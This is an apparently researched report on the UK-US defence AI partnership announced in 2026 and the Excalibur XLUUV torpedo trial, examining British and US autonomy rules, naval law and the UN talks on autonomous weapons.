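The partnership is supposed to bring together two organisations, one in each defence ministry. Britain's is the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (RAID). Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, launched it during London Tech Week in June 2026, three months before the announcement in New York. RAID reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the British armed forces, and has £100 million from the government's Defence Investment Plan.

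RAID's job is to find military problems that AI might solve, test products against them, and get the successful ones into use. The government's page *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* lists four areas in which it will start:

- processing intelligence and supporting decisions
- combining information from many sources, including the electromagnetic spectrum, to understand what is happening in an operation
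- making military planning faster and more adaptable
- using AI in autonomous and uncrewed systems

Only the last has an obvious connection with a vessel like Excalibur. The other three mostly concern software that helps people in a headquarters.

In *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*, the government said the taskforce also had exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls so that it could keep up with the technology. The government also promised "strict policies and assurance processes" and a new advisory group with technical and ethical experts. The exemptions are compatible with these promises if they cover purchasing and paperwork but leave the safety checks in place. The announcement does not define the exemptions that precisely.

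Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said at the launch that he did not want "just another piece of window dressing". Some potential suppliers were unconvinced. The following week, Martin Coulter reported in the technology news site Sifted that founders and investors thought the Ministry of Defence's slow procurement could undermine the taskforce. Their concern was reasonable, because a small team can choose a good product in weeks and then wait much longer for a fleet-wide purchase.

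The American partner is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department created the office in 2022 by merging several teams that worked on data, software and AI. The office helps the American armed forces obtain and use such tools. In July 2025 it awarded four American AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, so a single contract could exceed the British taskforce's entire £100 million.

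### Protecting infrastructure

Downing Street said the partnership would help Britain protect critical national infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space". The term normally covers essential systems such as power stations, water supplies and communications networks, rather than sea lanes and airspace. But the safety of ships, aircraft and undersea cables depends on detecting threats in those areas.

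Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) suggests that AI might pick out unusual activity, prioritise surveillance data for human review, and coordinate uncrewed vehicles. For example, a program might compare the tracks of thousands of ships with a map of seabed cables and alert an analyst when a ship slows down over a cable for no clear reason. A patrol aircraft or drone could then take a closer look.

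Suppose 10,000 ships pass over British cables in a month and the crews of five intend harm. If such a system wrongly flagged 1% of the other ships, it would raise about 100 false alarms, so even if it caught all five, about 95% of its alerts would be wrong. That may be acceptable if an alert only sends a drone to look, but it would be a very poor basis for using force. This is one reason Business Quarter stresses clear operating limits and human oversight for this kind of work.

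A heavyweight torpedo might deter an enemy submarine in a war, but it doesn't help find a damaged cable or prove who cut it, and a navy would be unlikely to sink a merchant ship in peacetime for dragging its anchor. Downing Street mentioned both detection and deterrence among the partnership's aims, and the firing is relevant only to deterrence.

Other allied trials that summer were much closer to the partnership's stated purpose. Rafidiarimanda describes how the American and Australian navies tested autonomous systems for protecting undersea infrastructure off Hawaii in July, during the Rim of the Pacific exercise. In Lanternfish, a six-week exercise off Australia, the three AUKUS navies tried to combine many different vehicles and sensors into one surveillance network. These trials received far less attention than the torpedo firing, though they would have been a better introduction to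 a partnership on infrastructure.

### From "launch of work" to December

Downing Street was inconsistent about how far the partnership had got. The main text of its release announced "the launch of work" on a new partnership, which suggests that officials still had to decide what it would contain. Burnham, quoted in the same release, referred to "our new defence partnership", as if it already existed. In his speech that evening he used the word "developing", which fits the main text.

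According to Business Quarter, by 23 September the government had published no delivery timetable, spending commitment or list of projects. Ministers had allocated the taskforce's £100 million to RAID for its own work, not for the partnership, and Downing Street did not say how much of it, if any, would go on joint projects with the Americans.

On 24 August, a month before the announcement of 22 September, the British government published the Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) on AI cooperation with Ukraine. A declaration of intent usually creates no legal obligation, but Parliament and the public can check the two governments' actions against it. Britain and the United States published no comparable document with the September announcement.

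No such text appears to have followed by early December 2026, nor any budget or joint programme. The only public details of the partnership at that point were a stated aim and the names of two organisations. The AUKUS announcements that autumn, about new payloads for uncrewed vehicles, were part of the signature project that the three defence ministers had launched in May. Ten weeks is a short time for two defence ministries to agree on security rules and projects, and some of the work may be secret.

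### What the firing had to do with AI

Downing Street linked the torpedo firing only loosely to the AI partnership. The headline and opening sentence used the word "as" to connect the firing with cooperation on technology, and the main text said that the AI partnership would "build on" technology from AUKUS, with the firing as an example. Downing Street did not claim that AI fired the torpedo, chose a target or steered Excalibur, but a hurried reader could easily think that the trial had tested military AI.

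Little is known about the role of AI in the trial. Excalibur has autonomy software from Marine AI, which its suppliers say can plan routes and avoid obstacles. Neither government has said whether that software, an operator or a fixed plan steered the vessel on 13 September. The "software integration" that the US Navy mentioned concerned the link between the torpedo and the vessel, which need not involve AI.

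The two AI organisations do not seem to have been involved either. Rafidiarimanda, citing the US Navy, names neither among the bodies that led the project, and RAID did not exist when an American naval office approved the firing in February 2026. The trial is therefore good evidence that the two navies can work together on a weapon, but little evidence of how well a new British taskforce and a large American AI office will cooperate on surveillance software.

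It is reasonable to mention the torpedo trial and the AI partnership together, because work on AI could eventually make the hardware tested in Scotland more useful. An armed uncrewed submarine operating far from help would need better software to navigate and interpret its sonar, and the allies would want their systems to exchange data. These needs are a reason to expect a connection in future, but they don't show that the trial was connected to the partnership.

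### Global rules and an American partner

Defence journalists led with the torpedo, while much of the general press focused more on Burnham's position on AI. He told the General Assembly that decisions about the technology were "too important to be left to chance" and that elected governments should make them. His aim for the G20 is a single set of global principles and standards. Stan reports that hours before Burnham's speech, Trump had told the same assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme to control AI.

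This is a serious obstacle. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States, as a member, can block any standards it dislikes or agree only to very weak ones. Burnham's comparison with the financial crisis is less encouraging than he made it sound, because in 2009 the American government supported the London summit's coordinated response.

The defence partnership does not itself contradict the British call for rules. Governments often exempt military uses when they regulate AI, as the European Union did in its AI Act, and two armed forces can agree on data formats without a global treaty. Trump's objection to international control does not rule out standards that countries adopt voluntarily. Burnham could fairly argue that a government with influence in Washington has a better chance of changing US policy.

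The partnership fits less well with the role Burnham wanted for Britain. Before the speech he said the country could be an "honest broker" on AI because it had good relations with the United States and Europe and "a strong dialogue" with China. *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US* (Carter, 2026) similarly describes him as presenting Britain as a possible bridge. Chinese officials might reasonably question Britain's neutrality after it announced military AI work with the United States, especially since the news came with that of a torpedo firing. However, Britain has been an American ally for generations, and China presumably never considered it neutral.

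### Whose AI would defend Britain?

The Russian state outlet Sputnik, which has an interest in making Britain look weak, framed the announcement as a loss of independence. Its headline, *UK Ties Critical Infrastructure Defence More Closely to US AI Systems* (2026), goes further than the announcement itself. Downing Street had announced that two organisations would work together, not that Britain would buy American systems.

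If an ally stops supplying torpedoes, the ones already in store will work for some time. But if Britain relied on an AI service that ran on an American company's computers, a change of policy in Washington or a dispute with the company could end its access the same day. The supplier might also change the software in a way that suited its American customers but made it worse at recognising activity around British cables. Given the scale of the American office's contracts, joint work would quite likely start from American products.

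Downing Street spoke of AI "developed on both sides of the Atlantic" and of "interoperable" capabilities. If "interoperable" is accurate, each country would keep its own systems. Britain could also run American software on computers it controls, which would protect it from a sudden loss of service but not from a lack of updates. An agreement would have to include such protections, and the governments have not published any terms.

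The British government has put some money into domestic suppliers. RAID's first partners include Rowden, a British engineering company that had recently received £25 million from the state-owned National Wealth Fund, partly to develop national security technology under British control. On 2 December 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, named the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026).

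Rafidiarimanda complained more about British performance than about American influence. He called the firing "a short respite" for the Royal Navy after missed deadlines and rising costs in its submarine programmes, and saw Pillar 2 as an experiment that still lacked investment and large-scale use. He pointed out that Australia had decided to spend up to 1.7 billion Australian dollars on a fleet of Ghost Shark uncrewed submarines after its own trials. Britain had announced a partnership after its trial, but no order for more vessels.

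## Who decides to fire, and what the law requires

A torpedo attack involves three decisions: whether to accept a sonar contact as a target, whether to launch, and how to steer the torpedo on its final run. In a crewed submarine, the sonar team works out what the contact probably is, and the captain then accepts it as a target and orders the launch. The torpedo steers itself on that final run.

Torpedoes have homed without human help since 1943, when Germany and the United States both introduced weapons that steered towards the noise of propellers. German crews had orders to dive deep after firing one, in case it homed on their own submarine. After firing a Mk 48, a crew can redirect it or shut it down as long as its guidance wire is intact.

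The torpedo homes in the same way when its launcher has no crew, but people outside the vessel must then approve the target and order the launch, or leave those decisions to software. An admiral might name a target before the vessel sails and let the software decide when to fire. An operator might instead order a launch against a contact that only the software has examined. Neither government has said who gave the order on 13 September, so the trial doesn't show how they would make these decisions in a war.

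The US Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service in 1979, launched torpedoes without anyone approving each shot. It was anchored in deep water, where it listened for submarines and released a lightweight torpedo at one that came close enough. Because the mine stayed in place, planners could keep their own submarines away from it. An XLUUV moves, so the people who authorise it to fire have to consider everywhere it might be when it fires.

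### British policy

The Ministry of Defence set out its approach to military AI in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, published in June 2022. The ministry adopted five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. It also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. It said this could mean real-time supervision, or limits that people set on the system beforehand.

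Joint Service Publication 936, on dependable AI, later set out more detailed rules for how the ministry's staff should apply the principles when they buy, build and use such systems. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, version 1.1 dates from 13 November 2024 and calls for "appropriate human oversight". Its article, which also covers events of September 2025, treats that version as current.

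Involvement differs from oversight for a submerged vessel. An operator who reads its reports six hours late has some oversight but can't intervene. Someone may also have been involved by setting its patrol area a week earlier, yet know nothing about the ship it has just detected. The British wording could allow either arrangement, and the word "appropriate" lets the ministry judge whether it is enough. The AI rules might not apply to a vessel that fires on a simple timer or a fixed plan, although the law of war would.

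British governments have also said that they have no fully autonomous weapons and do not intend to develop any. In the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, the government argued that, to maintain stability, states would need to embrace what AI offers. The two positions are compatible only if "fully autonomous" is defined narrowly, so that it excludes, for example, any weapon whose area and targets a person has limited in advance.

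### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that human judgment does not require manual control, but people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

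The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A homing torpedo can count as semi-autonomous even though it steers itself, if the crew chose the target and fired in a way that made the torpedo's sonar unlikely to find anything else. The directive does not cover weapons that an operator guides manually by wire.

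An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla, but a type of vessel does not qualify. An armed XLUUV ordered to sink one identified submarine could therefore remain semi-autonomous. If it were ordered to sink any Kilo-class submarine in a certain area, the software would choose the target, and the XLUUV would be an autonomous weapon.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The Scottish trial probably required neither approval, because Excalibur is British and the directive does not count tests and experiments as fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but the annual defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver.

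Weapons that defend an uncrewed vessel under an operator's supervision are exempt from the review. The exemption would be little use to an XLUUV on a long dive, because operators could not contact the vessel to supervise it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the earlier version of the directive, required that if the link to an uncrewed platform failed, a semi-autonomous weapon aboard must not engage targets that no authorised operator had selected. The 2023 version omits this requirement. A weapon that began to choose its own targets would still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon and need senior approval, but engineers no longer have a plain instruction about what the weapon must do when the link drops.

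A further revision is overdue. In June 2026 Donald Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in September at the latest. The Pentagon had published nothing by late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. No new version appears to have followed by early December.

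Trump's memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also requires military AI to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and correct it as needed. A strict reading would rule out an armed vessel that nobody can contact for days. The Pentagon is more likely to accept limits set in advance as a form of control, as the British ministry does.

A US Senate panel has approved a bill with stricter wording. It would require supervision by human operators, a means of stopping an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require records of how a system selected its targets. An XLUUV could easily store these records, but for constant supervision it would have to stay near a support ship or keep an antenna near the surface. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous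 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) argued for a more modest update of the existing definitions.

### Firing when nobody can reach the vessel

The simplest arrangement is for a person to order each shot. Even a slow acoustic link could carry the order in a second or two, but a sonar image that would let the operator check the target could take hours to send. The operator might instead have to approve a line of text from the vessel's software giving a type of ship, a bearing and a confidence percentage. The operator would still decide whether to fire, but would have almost nothing to check the software against.

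The delay on an acoustic link matters much less than being out of range. During a 20-second delay, a target submarine at 10 knots moves about 100 metres, which a homing torpedo can easily make up. If the uncrewed vessel comes up to use an antenna every six hours, a target at that speed could be 60 nautical miles away before anyone answers.

Before the vessel leaves, commanders could instead give it authority to fire. They would set an area, a period and a description of the target, and the software would launch a torpedo if a contact matched. The vessel could then stay deep and silent, but the information behind the authority would go out of date. An allied submarine travelling at 10 knots could arrive from 240 nautical miles away within 24 hours. Allied navies already assign areas to their submarines to prevent collisions and mistaken attacks, and they would have to keep everyone out of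 the armed vessel's area until its authority expired.

A war might also end while the vessel was submerged. An XLUUV with a very low frequency radio receiver could pick up a ceasefire order from just below the surface without transmitting. It would have to come up often enough to do so, and its commanders would want its authority to fire to lapse if no message arrived.

The third option is to withhold fire whenever the link is down. This fits the current US directive, which requires a weapon to stop or request further instructions if it cannot complete an attack within the limits its operators intended. A vessel with no link cannot request instructions, so it has to stop. But an enemy could then disarm it by jamming its communications. It would also be unable to fire for most of an ordinary patrol, since a deep, quiet vessel is usually out of contact. And this option would not recall a torpedo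 that had already been launched.

| Arrangement | Who accepts the target | British policy | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders each shot | The operator, possibly on thin evidence | Fits | Semi-autonomous |
| Advance authority against one identified vessel | A commander, before departure | Probably fits, with tight limits | Probably semi-autonomous |
| Advance authority against a type of vessel | The software | Disputable | Autonomous, so senior review |
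| No firing without a link | The operator, while in contact | Fits | Semi-autonomous |

Withholding fire is by far the easiest option to defend for Excalibur, because the vessel is experimental and neither navy has published evidence that its software can tell one ship from another. The case for advance authority would be stronger in a declared war, in a closed area of deep water, and against submarines only, which are also the conditions in which a navy would most want to use an armed XLUUV.

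### Can a vessel without a crew be a warship?

Under Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), a warship must belong to a state's armed forces, carry external marks of its nationality, be commanded by a commissioned officer, and be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The definition goes back to a 1907 treaty on converting merchant ships into warships. Governments at the time wanted to prevent the return of privateers, which were private ships that made war for profit.

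Warship status matters because, by long custom, only warships may carry out attacks at sea in wartime. It matters less for protection from seizure in peacetime, since other government ships on non-commercial service have immunity too.

On a literal reading, Excalibur does not meet the definition of a warship. A crew means people, manning a ship ordinarily means being aboard it, and the governments that wrote the definition had only ships with people aboard in mind. If that reading is right, a state that sends an uncrewed vessel to attack shipping is using a vessel that has no right to take part in hostilities.

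The opposing argument is that Article 29 does not contain the words "on board", and that a disciplined naval team ashore serves the article's purpose, making a state answerable for the ships that fight for it, as well as a team at sea does. The US Navy took this view in its 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations, which allows for remote crews. The United States has not joined the 1982 convention, but it accepts the same definition of a warship.

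Some lawyers avoid the question by treating an uncrewed vehicle as equipment of the warship or unit that sends it out, much like a missile or a torpedo. This works well for a small drone that leaves a submarine's tube and returns to it, but is less convincing for an XLUUV that sails from Plymouth by itself and launches its own weapons.

The broader reading seems better for a vessel in regular contact with a naval team. It is harder to defend when the vessel is out of contact for a week, because an officer who cannot give it orders commands it only formally. A more practical difficulty is that some of the people running Excalibur may be employees of MSubs, which carries out the trials under contract, and they are not under military discipline. That is fine on a British test range, but the navy would need its own people in charge before it used such a vessel in a war.

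Some rules apply whether or not an XLUUV is legally a ship. Article 20 of the convention requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles", which include XLUUVs, to travel on the surface and show their flag in another country's territorial sea.

### Torpedoes that miss

Hague Convention VIII of 1907, to which Britain and the United States are parties, forbids "torpedoes which do not become harmless when they have missed their mark". Torpedoes at the time ran straight, and one that missed could drift like a mine and sink any ship that hit it.

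The drafters did not foresee a torpedo that could turn round and attack again, as the Mk 48 can, so readings differ on when it has missed its mark. The more common view is that a torpedo has missed only when its run is over. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by an international group of experts, accordingly requires torpedoes to sink or become harmless once they have completed their run. On a stricter reading, the Mk 48 has missed the first time it passes the target and should become harmless then. That reading has little practical support, because navies have for decades used homing torpedoes that search again, on the basis of the more common view.

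Neither reading depends on who launched the torpedo, so a launch from Excalibur complies with the rule if the torpedo does. An exercise torpedo without a warhead easily complies.

A harder case is a vessel that lies in wait and launches a torpedo when a suitable target comes close, as CAPTOR did. The rules differ depending on whether it counts as a submarine or a mine. The 1907 convention restricts mines separately, mainly those that explode on contact, and the US directive on autonomous weapons does not apply to mines. Calling an armed XLUUV a mobile mine would be a poor argument, because the vessel can travel hundreds of miles and return, but a navy might be tempted to make it to avoid the directive's senior review.

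### Identifying targets and calling off attacks

The law of armed conflict permits attacks only on military objectives. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian. Britain has ratified the protocol, but the United States has not. The article mainly protects civilians on land, but both countries accept similar duties at sea as customary law.

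These duties are easier to meet against submarines than against ships. Almost any large submarine at depth is military, although it may belong to an ally or a neutral country. Many merchant ships, ferries and fishing boats use the surface, and a torpedo that loses its target may home on one of them. When crews fire at a submarine, they can reduce this risk by setting a ceiling that the torpedo must not rise above. An uncrewed launcher could load the same setting, but a ceiling does not help when the target is on the surface.

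The disagreement is over when people must exercise their judgement. Supporters of a new treaty generally argue that someone must understand the particular situation at the time of the attack, because legal duties fall on people and cannot be passed to a program. The United States holds that people can meet these duties earlier, by choosing the weapon, area, time and target. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government also argued that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians.

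Much depends on what counts as "feasible". Suppose an operator ashore learns that Excalibur's target is a hospital ship. The operator can stop the attack only with a communications link to the submarine or, after launch, a guidance wire to the torpedo. Without either, a defender would say that calling off the attack was not feasible, just as it would not be for a crewed submarine whose guidance wire had snapped. A critic would answer that the navy created the problem by sending out an armed vessel it could not contact. The critic has the better case in busy waters, where commanders could foresee the problem, but a weaker one in an area closed to civilian shipping.

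The Second Geneva Convention also requires the parties to take all possible measures after an engagement to rescue survivors. Excalibur has no room for survivors. Crewed submarines often can't take them aboard either, but their captains can see people in the water and decide whether to risk reporting the survivors' position.

Article 36 of the same protocol also requires Britain to review the legality of any new weapon or method of warfare. Homing torpedoes, including the Mk 48, are old, but launching one from an uncrewed vessel that may be out of contact is arguably a new method. The government has not published a review of this combination of weapon and vessel, and it does not normally publish such reviews.

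### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. By December 2025 a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) had provisionally agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon. The group's *Rolling text* (2025) describes it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. An XLUUV whose software chose targets for a Mk 48 would fit this description, because the vessel and the torpedo would count as one combination. ThePrint reported that the draft also called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which is close to the British formula.

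Britain has supported rules that build on existing law. In 2025 all three AUKUS countries and eight others submitted draft articles of this kind, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). That November the United Kingdom (2025) praised the expert group's talks as "constructive and detailed". But Britain has been slower to commit to a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states, including France and Germany, declared the draft ready for formal negotiations. Britain did not join them, and Article 36, a campaign group named after the rule on reviewing weapons, complained about this in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

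American opposition has been more open. In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two UN resolutions on military AI that most countries supported (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). As the expert group's final round of talks closed in September 2026, the two countries' objections also made diplomats doubt that the group would reach agreement, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

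The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a United Nations meeting, but only after heavy cuts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a *Washington Post* investigation that found the United States and Russia had forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Xinhua's Tan, citing the same investigation, adds that the two delegations removed demands for "predictable" and "reliable" weapons. Each delegation had about ten lawyers working on the text in a closed session, and smaller delegations could not keep up. Some of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so the United States apparently objected to accepting them internationally.

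The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the conference decides by consensus, so any country could block it. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened during the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2am the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both, and by 3.30am "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions had gone.

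Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the same outcome. Countries agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that it could also be viewed pessimistically. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

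Both reports blame Russia and the United States for the weak result, and neither singles out Britain. Britain now has two more years in its preferred forum, on terms that let the United States, its closest military partner, veto the outcome. Løvold argues that countries serious about a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere, as they did with the ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. Britain joined that ban, but the United States did not. A similar split over autonomous weapons would make it awkward for Britain to arm a submarine with American torpedoes, because it would have accepted limits on their use that did not bind the United States.

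## Plans for armed uncrewed submarines and the North Atlantic, from October 2026

### Project Cutlass

The US Navy plans to follow the Scottish firing with Project Cutlass, which will use a different vessel, the Dive-XL, an extra-large uncrewed underwater vehicle from the American defence company Anduril. According to Naval Today, the US Department of the Navy will carry out the project with "its international partners", which leaves Britain's part unclear. The September announcement gave no dates, and no results appear to have followed by early December 2026.

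One aim is to collect "advanced payload integration data", which probably means measurements of how a vessel and its payload affect each other, such as how far the vessel rises or tilts when it releases a weapon. The Scottish trial should have produced some of these measurements for Excalibur. Testing a second vessel with a different weight and shape would show which of them apply more widely.

The project will also examine "command and control architectures", meaning who can give the vessel orders, over which links, and what it does when the links fail. A patrol lasting weeks would face most of these problems, which a short trial on an instrumented range could avoid.

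Finally, Cutlass will try out "tactical employment scenarios", or ways of using the vessel in a fight. One of the harder parts is escaping after firing, because the noise of the torpedo reveals roughly where the vessel is. A crewed submarine can speed away, but an XLUUV travelling at 5 knots would move only about 1.5 kilometres in ten minutes. A torpedo fired back at it at 50 knots would cover that distance in one minute.

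The US Navy has not explained why it changed vessels, but availability is a likely reason. Britain has only one Excalibur, which has its own trials to complete, while the US Navy had already arranged to test the Dive-XL. Breaking Defense's *DIU, Navy tap Anduril to prototype Dive-XL autonomous submarine* describes a contract under the Combat Autonomous Maritime Platform project, which requires a long-range demonstration within four months of the award. The Defense Innovation Unit, which helped to lead the Mk 48 trial, is also behind that contract. Another likely reason is that a navy that wants to buy armed XLUUVs would learn more from a vessel already in production than from a one-off.

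### The Dive-XL and Ghost Shark

Australia's Ghost Shark is a version of Anduril's Dive-XL. TWZ's *Copperhead Torpedo-Like Underwater Kamikaze Drones Rolled Out By Anduril* uses the names interchangeably, but Dave Allen of Anduril UK distinguished between them in Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy’s Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?*, published on 27 November 2026. He called Ghost Shark "a very specific capability for Australia", where Anduril builds it with payloads that the Australian navy chose. Allen said the company could adapt the underlying Dive-XL technology for other customers.

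Work on Ghost Shark began in 2022, the year Britain ordered Excalibur. Cowan's *Anduril Australia set to deliver first Ghost Shark AUV* reports that Anduril, the Australian navy and Australian defence scientists shared the cost of a three-year, US$100 million programme. They planned three prototypes and unveiled the first in April 2024, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy selects Anduril Dive-XL autonomous submarine*. Australia then committed up to A$1.7 billion to a fleet. Anduril expected to deliver the first production vessel in January 2026, a few weeks after the Royal Navy formally took over its single experimental vessel.

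The Dive-XL also has a longer stated range and more payload space than Excalibur. Glitchwire's *Anduril maritime autonomy stack wants to reshape undersea warfare* gives figures, apparently the maker's, of over 2,000 nautical miles and about 11.4 cubic metres. Excalibur's are 1,000 miles and eight or nine cubic metres. A Mk 48 takes up only about 1.3 cubic metres but needs almost six metres of clear length, so the volume alone doesn't show whether one would fit.

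Anduril has its own weapon for the Dive-XL. Seapower (2025) reported that the company had introduced Copperhead, a family of small underwater vehicles in two sizes, the 100 and the 500. Either can carry sensors or, in the M version, a warhead. Anduril says a Dive-XL could hold dozens of the smaller torpedoes or several of the larger ones, and that they would cost much less than a Mk 48. If Cutlass used Copperheads, it would test the use of many cheap weapons rather than the single powerful one in the Scottish trial.

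Anduril gives the cheaper Copperhead's speed as more than 30 knots, while outside estimates for the Mk 48 are nearer 55. Some nuclear-powered submarines can exceed 30 knots, so a Copperhead might hit one by surprise but struggle to chase it. TWZ also relays the argument that Copperheads save money because their owners can recover and reuse them. That helps in training, although navies already recover exercise versions of the Mk 48. In a war, reusing a Copperhead that had missed would mean recovering an armed torpedo.

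### Russian activity in the North Atlantic

Britain's interest in large uncrewed submarines comes mainly from Russian activity near its waters. The best-known vessel involved is the Yantar, which Russia calls an oceanographic research ship and Britain calls a spy ship. It carries small submersibles that can work on the deep seabed, where many communications cables lie. In January 2025 John Healey, then Defence Secretary, told MPs that a British submarine had surfaced close to the Yantar two months earlier to show the ship's crew that the navy was watching. In November 2025 Healey said people aboard the Yantar had pointed lasers at the pilots of a British patrol aircraft.

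The Royal Navy (2025) cited the Yantar again on 8 December, along with a wider resurgence in Russian submarine activity. It added that British defence intelligence had found that Russia was modernising its fleet to target undersea cables. The navy did not publish the evidence for this official assessment of Russian intentions. Britain later raised Russian submarine activity in the Atlantic in a joint statement to the OSCE, a European security organisation.

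Recent damage to cables and pipelines shows that the risk is real, but the best-documented cases involve ships' anchors. In October 2023 the anchor of a Hong Kong-flagged container ship, the Newnew Polar Bear, damaged a gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. On Christmas Day 2024 the tanker Eagle S, which was carrying Russian oil, damaged a power cable between the same two countries. Investigators have found it very hard to prove that anyone ordered such damage. It is not safe to assume that Russia is behind every incident. German prosecutors have pursued Ukrainian suspects over the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022.

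In the North Atlantic, navies need to watch the seabed in peacetime, when they can seldom use force, and be able to sink Russian submarines in a war. Armed XLUUVs are relevant mostly to the wartime task.

### Too few attack submarines

Crewed attack submarines are Britain's best means of following Russian submarines, but too few are ready for sea. The Royal Navy is due to have seven Astute-class boats. The sixth, HMS Agamemnon, entered service in September 2025 but did not reach its Scottish base until October 2026. The seventh, Achilles, is still under construction, delayed by a 2024 fire at the Barrow shipyard. Willett (2026), in *UK MoD signs GBP 8.7 billion nuclear submarine maintenance contract*, cites assessments that the navy has occasionally had no attack submarine available for operations.

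The shortage has as much to do with maintenance as with construction. On 26 November 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced an £8.7 billion, five-year contract with Babcock, the company that maintains the submarines, with incentives for getting them back to sea faster. The contract also covers work at naval bases and on the boats that carry Britain's nuclear missiles, whose maintenance queues have led to increasingly long patrols. The government plans to buy three floating dry docks for Faslane, where the submarines are based, according to Naval News' *UK DIP Details Platform Types to Underpin Royal Navy Hybrid Force Structure*.

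Trevithick suggests that armed uncrewed vessels could help fill gaps in submarine coverage. They might do so for some tasks, such as guarding a narrow passage, but they could not follow a fast submarine across the Atlantic or carry many weapons. Britain would therefore still need to get its Astute submarines back to sea.

### Atlantic Bastion

Atlantic Bastion is the navy's wider plan to combine crewed and uncrewed vessels, aircraft and sensors. In September 2025 General Sir Gwyn Jenkins, the head of the navy, described it as one of three related programmes. Of the other two, Atlantic Shield would defend against missiles and drones, and Atlantic Strike would provide long-range weapons for striking back. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organisation, says the three programmes are meant to counter Russia in the North Atlantic and High North, protect underwater infrastructure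 and strengthen NATO's deterrence. The UK Government's *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia* describes protecting cables and pipelines as central to Atlantic Bastion.

The first stage is an unarmed surveillance service called Atlantic Net. Scott's *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner* places it in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. A contractor will own and operate the equipment under naval oversight. AI software will sort the underwater sound and send the more interesting parts to a control centre, where naval staff will analyse them. Naval News' *UK sets out Project CABOT ambition to deploy autonomous ASW screen* describes this arrangement as a way to get more sensors to sea while freeing naval vessels for other work.

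In a later stage the navy would own and run the uncrewed vessels itself. It has proposed two types, the Type 92 "sloop" and the Type 93 "chariot". The Type 92 is probably a surface vessel that listens under water, as the Project Cabot report and the UK Defence Journal both describe it. Some writers list it as a submarine because official documents call it an "uncrewed underwater sensing platform". The Type 93 is the XLUUV, and the name "chariot" recalls the torpedo-shaped craft that British divers rode into enemy harbours in the Second World War.

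### The Type 93: no design, number or date

The Type 93 was still at an early stage in late 2026. Keir Starmer's government included it in the Defence Investment Plan of 30 June, three weeks before Andy Burnham replaced him. On 15 July a defence minister told Parliament that the ministry had not decided how many to buy or when to build them, and that it would set detailed requirements during the concept and assessment phases (UK Parliament, *Submarines*, 2026).

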